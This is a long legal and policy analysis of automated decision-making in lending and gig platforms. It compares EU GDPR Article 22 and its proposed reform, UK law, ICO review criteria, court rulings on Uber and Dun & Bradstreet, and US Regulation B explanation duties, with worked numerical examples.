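A bank that earns €300 on a good loan of €5,000 can afford to spend €3 per application on human review, and probably €10. If it says it has to refuse people automatically, it means it would rather spend less. A shop selling headphones on credit may earn only €3 from the loan, so 20 minutes of an employee's time would cost more than the loan brings in. The same software could therefore be necessary for the shop but only convenient for the bank. Customers at an online checkout want an answer in seconds, which is a good reason to automate approvals, but someone about to be refused loses less by waiting a day.

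### Consent and authorising laws

A bank that doubts it can show necessity may ask for explicit consent instead. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and consent is less likely to qualify if the firm makes a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not require. An applicant who must tick a box to have her application considered has little choice, particularly if every other lender requires the same consent.

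Consent is more convincing when the bank offers a choice on the same terms, such as a decision by software now or by an employee within two days. But offering this choice makes it hard for the bank to claim that full automation is contractually necessary for the same product, because it shows that the bank can decide without it. An applicant may withdraw her consent at any time, but this helps her little after a refusal, because withdrawal does not make the earlier decision unlawful.

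The last exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, and the preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The Court narrowed this exception in the first *SCHUFA* case, holding that the authorising law may not excuse a firm from the GDPR's general principles or from having a lawful basis for its data. Nor may a state settle the legitimate-interest balancing once and for all. A parliament can therefore allow automated credit scoring, but a law declaring that lenders' interests always outweigh borrowers' would not protect a credit agency.

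This is a little hard to reconcile with the insolvency ruling, in which the Court relied on a balance that a national legislature had struck. The rulings probably differ because Germany's six-month limit restricted the data, while a law that always favoured lenders would deny individuals the chance to have their own circumstances weighed.

### The Commission's rewrite of Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have settled the dispute over necessity in favour of lenders. The fact that a human could have taken the decision would no longer have counted against them. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft for negotiations among the member states, reproduces the Commission's explanation, which cites legal certainty and adds that a firm choosing between equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive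 one.

There is a reasonable case for this. A lender that wrongly judges automation to be "necessary" today breaches a prohibition, and the word is vague enough for honest lawyers to disagree about it. Firms that fear the prohibition may also have an employee approve refusals without properly reviewing them, which costs money and helps nobody. The applicant could still have obtained human intervention after a refusal.

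But the Commission's rewrite would also have removed the comparison that matters most to her, between software and staff, while keeping the one between different pieces of software. In Vorniceanu's *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the digital rights network EDRi objects that if necessity depends on how a firm has designed its service, automation becomes lawful because the business model relies on it. The online bank in the example could save its €3 per application simply by having no loan officers. In *How Europe's Digital Omnibus Could Gut Privacy Protections* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati expect automated decisions to become the default in practice. Many lenders already work that way, so the larger effect might be to protect existing practice from challenge.

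The member states dropped the looser reading of necessity early. Their draft of February 2026 also deleted the recital explaining it, according to EDRi. Governments had planned to agree on a common position in June, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The position they adopted on 21 October 2026 appears to leave Article 22 unchanged. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

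The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file, and members had tabled 1,840 amendments by the summer, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*. The committees' joint draft report of June 2026 keeps most of the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament's negotiators are therefore unlikely to revive the Commission's text, though members could still amend the report. According to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most of the centre-right European People's Party leans towards looser digital rules, while the centre-left defends the current ones. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027.

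The existing text remains ambiguous even if the Commission's wording never returns, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to resolve the question that the legislature has declined to answer.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has relaxed its rules further than the Commission proposed. Since 5 February 2026, a British lender has not had to show contractual necessity, consent or an authorising law to refuse a loan by software alone, unless it uses special categories of data. It must instead provide safeguards, including human intervention for applicants who ask for it.

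| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Permitted on the same three conditions | Permitted, with safeguards |
| Does it matter that staff could have decided? | Disputed; regulators say yes | No | No |

British lenders still have to justify their use of personal data. A bank will often rely on its legitimate interests, and must then show that the processing is necessary and that the applicant's interests do not override its own. Parliament also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, for which firms can skip weighing those interests, but it barred firms from relying on the list for solely automated decisions with significant effects. A lender whose software rejects suspected fraudsters without human involvement must therefore still weigh the applicant's interests against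 its own.

The best argument for the British approach is that it focuses on what happens to people. A refused applicant probably cares more about getting a wrong refusal corrected than about whether the bank could have hired more staff. The approach also lets a new lender without branches offer quick loans without first getting a legal opinion on what "necessary" means, and more competition may help people whom the large banks turn down.

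The weakness is that errors are corrected only if the applicant asks for a review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals rest on wrong data, such as a repaid debt still listed as unpaid. If one refused applicant in 20 asks for a review, and those with wrong data are no more likely to ask than others, an employee will look at only two or three of the 50 cases. Even if people with wrong data are five times as likely to ask, about 37 errors will remain. A strict reading of the GDPR would have required the online bank to have an employee look at all 50 files before refusing anyone, although a hurried employee might still miss some errors.

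The British rule seems better for small loans, where a refusal does the customer little harm and an employee's time would cost more than the lender earns. For a loan of €5,000, and even more so for larger ones, €3 per application is a modest price for having someone look at a refusal before it takes effect, and the prohibition at least requires a bank to explain why it won't pay it. That advantage exists only if regulators ask for the explanation, because a bank that has never had to defend its claim that automation is necessary is in much the same position as a British bank.

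## What a human reviewer must be able to do

An employee who looks at refusals changes a lender's legal position only if she really considers them. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, distinguishes this review from the one that an organisation owes people after a solely automated decision. The UK regulator, the ICO, calls the first "human involvement" and the second "human intervention". It expects nearly the same abilities of the reviewer in both, according to *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM).

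### The British criteria

In its draft of March 2026, the ICO lists five things that make human involvement meaningful. The person should:

1. review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
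5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

An employee can have influence without authority, or the reverse. A clerk who may add a note to a file for her manager has some influence but no authority. A manager may have full authority on paper but no influence in practice, because the software gives him only a "confirm" button.

An organisation can document a reviewer's authority and training with a job description and a course certificate. It is harder to document whether the reviewer took the relevant data into account, because that depends on what they did with each file. The ICO therefore tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

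In the ICO's example of a decision with sufficient human review, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This case is easy because the manager can understand everything the system recorded. The ICO warns that profiling is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge fully, and a loan officer looking at a credit score faces this problem.

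The reviewer must meet the criteria for every person before the organisation applies the decision, so spot checks do not satisfy the ICO. Spot checks also do not replace the review that an affected person must be able to request.

These criteria are still a draft, and the ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. Major changes to the criteria seem unlikely. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) reports that the regulator repeated in November that a decision with some human involvement can still fall under the rules. The finished guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

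### Applicants whose files nobody reads

The ICO's work on recruitment shows why it insists on a review for every person. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that more than 30 employers talked to the regulator voluntarily. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

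The ICO describes a manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the red candidates received solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked on each rejection, whereas the green candidates had meaningful human involvement.

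The ICO doesn't say how often this happened. The employers volunteered to talk to a regulator, so they are not a random sample and are probably more confident in their practices than most, which makes the finding more worrying. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

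Managers who read this way are using their time sensibly from the employer's point of view, since the green candidates are more likely to fill the post. A lender has a similar incentive. In the earlier example, the bank loses €2,700 on a bad loan and forgoes €300 when it turns away a good borrower, so an employee with a free hour protects more of the bank's money by checking doubtful approvals than by checking refusals. Unless the bank instructs them otherwise, staff will tend to spend their time on the applicants who need legal protection least.

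### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Uber told the lower court that its Operational Risk team took these decisions, and the drivers lost on that point. On appeal, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's description of its review process proved that a review had taken place. It overturned the lower court's finding on 4 April 2023, as Fountain Court Chambers reports.

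Uber's fraud review process looked respectable on paper. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts besides the software's output.

Three of the drivers won because Uber could not show how its team in Kraków had influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber did not show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent.

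The fourth driver lost. Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The ICO's criteria do not include an interview, and an interview can be a formality. But it is good evidence of meaningful review, because it leaves a trace and can give the reviewer facts that the software never had. A careful employee could also decide a driver's case from trip records alone, but the company would then need other proof, such as notes on what the employee checked. In practice, the ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable because a driver in London cannot know what happened in an office in Kraków.

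Because of the interview, the fourth driver also did not get an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Under the court's reading, a company that proves human involvement avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain, even if the algorithm did most of the decision-making. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which has granted a request for this information where the decision was not fully automated.

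On the same day, the court ruled largely in favour of drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that the court found Ola had wrongly refused to give them information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of trips. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) says that the court's three rulings that day treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. Eight months later, in *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice also accepted that a score could be a decision.

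The Uber drivers won their case but did not get their information quickly. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The fine of €824.99 million

The Dutch data protection authority's decision of 17 August 2026 concerned Uber drivers whose cases no employee had considered. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR so far, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber's systems flagged and suspended drivers suspected of taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The French regulator, the CNIL, which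 had received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that, contrary to the authority's finding, it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the rating-based deactivations in 2022, and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

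The figure of 126 covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, and the authority has not published how many drivers the temporary suspensions affected. The denial about permanent deactivations is also hard to reconcile with Uber's own account. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone.

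A better argument is that the suspensions were short, because a short block may limit fraud while somebody investigates. But a later review can only restore a driver's account, not a lost Saturday night's work. If an employee had examined each alert within minutes, Uber could have stopped most of the suspected fraud without leaving an innocent driver idle for long.

The fine looks large for a case involving 126 drivers because the authority based it on Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. Uber is appealing this fine and is still contesting the authority's fines from 2023 and 2024.

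In a pending Dutch collective action against Uber, the claimant, WIE International, goes further and argues that the company breaches Article 22 when its software sets the driver's pay for each trip and decides who is offered it. An employee can investigate a suspected fraud, but nobody can review the pay and allocation decisions for every trip before it starts. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to bring these decisions within one of the article's exceptions or change how it sets pay and allocates work.

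### The borrower's right to human intervention

In consumer credit, EU law no longer makes everything depend on whether a decision was solely automated. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies whenever the credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data. An applicant can invoke it even if a loan officer read her file and made the decision. She has a right to human intervention in three parts:

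- **An explanation.** She can ask the lender for a clear account of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. How detailed this has to be is a separate dispute.
- **Her own point of view.** She can tell the lender what she thinks it has missed or misunderstood.
- **A review.** She can ask the lender to review both the assessment of her creditworthiness and the decision on the loan.

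The order makes sense because she cannot say much about an assessment until she knows what went into it, and a reviewer with nothing new to consider will probably reach the same result. Under Article 18(9), the lender must tell her of a refusal without delay. Where applicable, the notice must also mention the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Such notices are needed because nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to research by the Dutch authority cited by PPC Land.

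Article 22C of the UK GDPR also requires information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. It covers all significant decisions, including those about jobs and benefits, but only if they are solely automated.

| | Article 18(8) of the directive | Article 22C of the UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Consumer credit checks that involve automated processing | Any significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
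| Explanation of the decision | When the applicant asks | Whether or not she asks |
| What the lender reviews | The assessment and the decision | The decision |
| Deadline for the review | None in Article 18 | One month, plus two for complex or multiple requests |

A British lender whose staff take a meaningful part in every refusal falls outside Article 22C, so its applicants lose the right to a review under that article. An EU lender gains less from involving its staff this way, because it must still offer a review under the directive.

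However, Article 18 of the directive does not specify what training, information or authority the reviewer needs. A lender could assign the review to a call-centre employee who simply reads the score aloud and confirms it. The word "review" ought to exclude that, and the Amsterdam ruling suggests that courts would examine what the reviewer actually did. But the ICO's draft gives lenders and applicants much clearer instructions.

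### Reviewing the refused loan

Suppose the woman whom the bank refused €5,000 asks for a review. Her predicted risk of default was 12%, and the bank's cut-off is 10%.

The ICO expects the reviewer to have all the relevant data and original facts the system used, plus anything the applicant adds. For this loan, the file should contain her application, the dated entries from the credit agency, her score, the cut-off and the factors that raised her predicted risk. The reviewer should also know the model's weaknesses, for instance that it overestimates the risk of people who have recently moved. If the bank bought the score, it has to get enough information from the agency for the reviewer to do more than repeat the number.

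The file may be wrong. For example, it lists a €900 debt as unpaid, but the applicant sends a receipt from March. The reviewer checks the receipt, corrects the entry and runs the model again. It now predicts a risk of 8%, and the applicant gets the loan.

The case is harder if every entry is correct but the data are incomplete. The applicant has just signed a permanent employment contract at higher pay, but the model uses only past income. Rerunning it would produce 12% again, so a reviewer who can only correct data cannot help her. That reviewer would not satisfy the ICO, which requires discretion to alter the decision. It is also doubtful that such a review would satisfy the directive, because the applicant may ask for a review of the decision as well as of the assessment.

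A reviewer needs to be free to conclude, from evidence that the model did not consider, that this applicant's risk is lower than the model predicted. She does not need to be free to reject the 10% limit because she finds it too strict. The bank may fairly object to that broader power, because if every reviewer could ignore the limit, it would no longer have a credit policy, and applicants who complain would get better terms than those who accept a refusal.

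The law also limits what the reviewer may do for the applicant. She cannot approve the loan out of sympathy, because the directive allows it only if the applicant is likely to repay. The lender must verify the information it uses, which here means checking the new contract. It cannot cancel the loan later because its own assessment was faulty, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. An employee who overturns a refusal therefore commits the bank to the loan, and will want a senior colleague's support if the evidence is weak.

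Her record should let someone else reconstruct what she did. A note saying only "Reviewed, no change" would not have helped Uber in the Amsterdam case. A useful note might state that she compared the agency's entries with the applicant's bank statement, accepted the new contract as evidence of income, and approved the loan because repayments would take 9% of the new salary instead of 14% of the old one. If she confirms the refusal, she should record why the applicant's points did not change the result.

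### How many hours it takes

Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applications a month, 3% of the refused applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 30 minutes. Assume also that an employee costs €30 an hour and works about 150 hours a month.

| | Review on request | Review of every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Files a month | 300 | 10,000 |
| Hours | 150 | 5,000 |
| Full-time employees | 1 | 33 |
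| Cost per refusal | €0.45 | €15 |

One employee can handle the requests for review, but reviewing every refusal would take a department because it would include the 9,700 people who do not ask. Each additional percentage point of refused applicants who ask adds 50 hours of work a month, so the bank saves money if its notices are hard to understand and fewer people ask.

As a compromise, a bank might have staff examine only the refusals close to the cut-off, say the 2,000 applicants with a predicted risk between 10% and 13%. That would take 1,000 hours. Those applicants would receive meaningful human involvement, but the other 8,000 would still receive solely automated decisions, so the bank would need safeguards for them. Choosing files this way suits cases in which small differences of judgment matter. It is worse at finding wrong data, because a serious mistake, such as another person's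 bankruptcy on the applicant's record, can push a reliable borrower's predicted risk to 40%, well above the range that staff review.

A regulator can use the same arithmetic to check a bank's claims. If a bank says two full-time employees consider all 10,000 refusals, they have 300 hours between them, or less than two minutes per file. That may be enough time to spot a missing page, but not to compare bank statements with a credit record.

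### Whether override rates prove anything

A regulator might also ask how often reviewers change the software's result (the override rate). Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes that guidance already in place told reviewers not to "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. "Routinely" is best read as "without thinking", which the override rate does not measure.

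Here, a refusal counts as mistaken if it rests on wrong data or ignores an important fact. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are mistaken, *d* the share of those mistakes that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of sound refusals that they overturn. The override rate is *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*. Very different offices can have the same rate, as these three do with 10,000 refusals each.

| | Mistaken refusals | Mistakes corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Override rate |
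|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful staff | 200 | 200 | 0 | 2% |
| Poor software, careless staff | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 2% |
| Good software, staff who pick files at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 2% |

A high overturn rate is also ambiguous. The ICO notes that if reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge, the system itself may have problems. If a regulator set a minimum rate, staff could meet it by overturning a few refusals at random, like those in the last row.

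Override figures are still worth collecting. A bank whose reviewers have confirmed 10,000 refusals in a row is in effect claiming that its data contained almost no mistakes, which is rarely true of credit records. If Uber had been able to point to drivers whom its team had cleared after the software flagged them, the Amsterdam court would have had some evidence that the team exercised judgment.

Measuring *d* directly is more informative. A bank can slip 50 invented files with known mistakes into its reviewers' queue, as researchers do in experiments, and count how many they catch. Catching 45 would show that their review is real, at least for mistakes of that kind, while catching only five would show that it isn't, even if every reviewer has a training certificate.

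Spot checks are also useful here, although they cannot replace a review. Suppose applicants challenge 300 of the bank's 10,000 refusals in a month, and reviewers overturn 60. The error rate may be different among the other 9,700, because people with a good case may be more likely to complain. To estimate it, the bank can have an experienced employee check a random sample of 200. If ten are mistaken, the best estimate is 485 mistaken refusals among the 9,700, about eight times the number corrected through requested reviews.

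## Explanations that make a challenge possible

The applicant could send her bank a receipt for the €900 debt only because she knew that the debt counted against her. Judges also need to see the grounds of a decision before they can test it, as the SyRI case showed. EU and American law both entitle a refused borrower to reasons, but EU law requires an explanation of how the system reached its result, while American law requires the main grounds of the refusal.

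### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in court papers. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy protected the rest.

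In October 2019 a federal court found that answer inadequate. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna had to enforce it and decided that the agency had done enough. The agency had added nothing to its answer since the ruling. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court. A court-appointed expert listed what she would need: her data, the formula, the value that each factor received, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to provide other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

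The Vienna court had also noticed that the score the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly be the score that had kept her from getting the contract.

The EU's Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*). The regulation mentions an explanation only in its preamble, while its articles promise "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court relied on the purpose of that information, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. They cannot do either properly if they don't understand the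 reasons.

The company must therefore explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. She must be able to tell which of her data it used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to tell how it used them. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining. If the real profile differed from the favourable score that CK received, the company had to explain the difference.

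### Why a formula will not do

The Court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step of the process is concise and intelligible enough as an answer.

Suppose the bank sends our loan applicant this equation, in which *p* is her predicted risk of default:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.44 + 0.45 × *U*

Here *U* is 1 if her record shows an unpaid debt and 0 otherwise, and −2.44 sums up the rest of her data. A statistician can work out that *p* is 12% with the debt and 8% without it, so the debt alone took her over the bank's 10% limit. Most applicants could not do this, and a real model may have hundreds of terms.

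As an alternative, the Court suggested telling the person how much a change in her data would have altered the result, which conveys the useful part of the equation in one sentence.

A formula can still help a consumer group check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false explanations, and CK's case shows that this worry was realistic. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. CK can check her own data under the general right of access, but she will usually need a regulator or court with access to both the explanation and the software to find out whether they match.

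### Who weighs the trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because, as in *SCHUFA*, a legislature may not decide in advance how competing interests should be balanced. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or court. That body weighs the company's interest against the person's under the principle of proportionality and may order full or partial disclosure.

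The Court did not say how much weight each side deserves, but partial disclosure will often be sensible. An applicant needs her own entries and their effect on her score, which reveal little to a competitor. The complete formula would help a competitor much more and, for the reason just given, would help her much less. A weakness of the procedure is that she cannot easily argue for the release of something she has never seen, so she depends on an official who understands the model well enough to know what she is missing.

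Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade association within two weeks of the ruling. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, that answers had to address the individual case, and that it could fine firms that failed to comply. That September it decided a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and a green electricity supplier. The supplier had rejected a customer about a minute after they applied, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ordered complete and understandable information within four weeks.

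### Banks that gave no usable reason

German regulators had begun to fine lenders for this before the Court ruled. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 because its software had rejected a customer's credit card application and the bank refused to give him reasons he could follow. *Computer sagt Nein* (BlnBDI, 2023), the commissioner's statement, explains that the customer could not contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case.

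In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications although their credit was good. When the customers asked why, the company replied, but its answers were too general for them to understand the refusals, according to the commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*.

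The Hamburg report distinguishes two duties. When a company collects an applicant's data, it must explain the criteria its system uses to decide. If the applicant later asks, the company must also say which factors were decisive in their case. Sweden's regulator had applied a strict version of the first duty to the payment company Klarna in March 2022. According to Mike, the regulator found that Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data used but should also have disclosed the circumstances that always lead to a refusal.

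The Hamburg company accepted its fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated. The company and the commissioner together drafted refusal letters that applicants can understand and that still protect the company's legitimate secrets. This weakens the common argument that a lender must choose between explaining a refusal and protecting its model.

### Specific reasons in American law

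American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B. A lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she may request them. The reasons given must be the principal ones, and Regulation B expressly rules out the common evasions of saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

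The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender using a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The duty applies whether software or a loan officer refused the loan, so an American lender cannot avoid it by involving a person in the decision, whereas a European company might avoid the GDPR's right to an explanation that way. But neither the Act nor Regulation B entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider the refusal. If she learns that she was refused because of an unpaid debt, and the entry is false, she can dispute it with the credit agency and apply again.

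The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued guidance on how this duty applies to modern models. In 2022 it stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them easily. In 2023 it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when the actual reason was different.

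On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 guidance, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 guidance. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* notes, but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

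This changed less than one might expect from the number. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, which makes no exception for complex models, and an appendix to Regulation B already bars lenders from simply ticking the closest reason on the form if the actual reason isn't listed. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau reads the law, and they may expect it to enforce the duty less actively.

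The bureau amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective 21 July. The abstract of the rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes to the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but does not mention refusal notices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. The bureau holds that the Act never allowed such claims. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, says in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* that the courts may well reject that view.

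The amendment makes individual reasons more important but also exposes their limits. "Short time at current address" may be a true and specific reason for each of 1,000 refusals, yet none of the letters would show that this factor mostly excludes one ethnic group.

### Whether Article 86 reaches credit scoring

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk and applies when an organisation bases a decision on their output, even if the decision is not solely automated. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

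Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide one. This may exclude our applicant, even though the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation.

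This is probably right for the €5,000 loan. A lender that properly explains the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision, as the directive requires, has little left to add, even if the words "only to the extent" mean that Article 86 still covers whatever the directive leaves out.

The conclusion is too broad for scores used outside consumer credit. Suppose a housing company buys an applicant's credit score, and an employee weighs it against her references and rejects her. The directive does not apply because nobody asked for a loan, and the GDPR's right may not apply because the employee exercised judgment. Article 86 of the AI Act could fill that gap, but the company might argue that it is not the "deployer", the Act's term for whoever uses the system, because the credit agency ran the software and sold the company only the score. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap under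 the GDPR in *SCHUFA*, but it has not yet had to address this one under the AI Act.

### One refusal written three ways

The bank could explain the refused loan in any of these ways:

- **Generic reason.** "Your application did not meet our lending criteria."
- **Specific reason.** "We refused your application mainly because a credit agency lists an unpaid debt of €900 in your name."
- **Changed data.** "From your application and credit record, our software estimated a 12% risk that you would not repay. Our limit is 10%. If the €900 debt had appeared as paid, the estimate would have been 8% and the software would have approved the loan."

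| | Regulation B | GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Article 86, where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reason | No | No | No |
| Specific reason | Yes, if it was the principal reason | Probably not alone, since it omits how the software used her data | No, since it omits the system's role |
| Changed data | Yes, if it leaves out no other principal reason | A court may accept it | Probably |

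Both the second and third letters would lead her to look for the receipt. The third also tells her that the receipt should be enough, which would help her decide whether a challenge is worth the trouble.

However, many different changes can reverse the same refusal, such as a higher salary or a smaller loan. Górski gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that the bank would have approved an applicant of 50. The customer can't change their age for a new application, but might be able to cancel some credit cards. The statement about age would still be very useful for a discrimination claim. If the bank can choose which change to mention, it can pick the one least likely to cause it trouble, so it should at least have to include the facts that weighed most heavily against the applicant.

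### When the explanation does not match the model

Each of the three letters depends on the bank knowing why its software refused the application. With a simple scorecard, staff can read the reasons from the points. A neural network has no such list of points, so engineers use a second program to explain its prediction. A common method called LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a particular application and reports what the simple model does. Another method, SHAP, divides the prediction among the factors by averaging how much each factor changes it when added, across every possible order of adding them.

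A SHAP explanation can be correctly calculated and still mislead. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk for an applicant who has recently moved house and changed jobs, but 9% for one who has done only one of these or neither. For our applicant, who has done both, SHAP attributes 1.5 of the extra three percentage points to the move and 1.5 to the job change. Without the move, her risk would have been 9%, and the bank would have approved the loan. But from the SHAP values she would naturally conclude that it would have been 10.5%, still above the limit.

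Overall weights cause a related problem. Górski points out that income may carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides a particular case. He notes that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal nevertheless required only overall weights.

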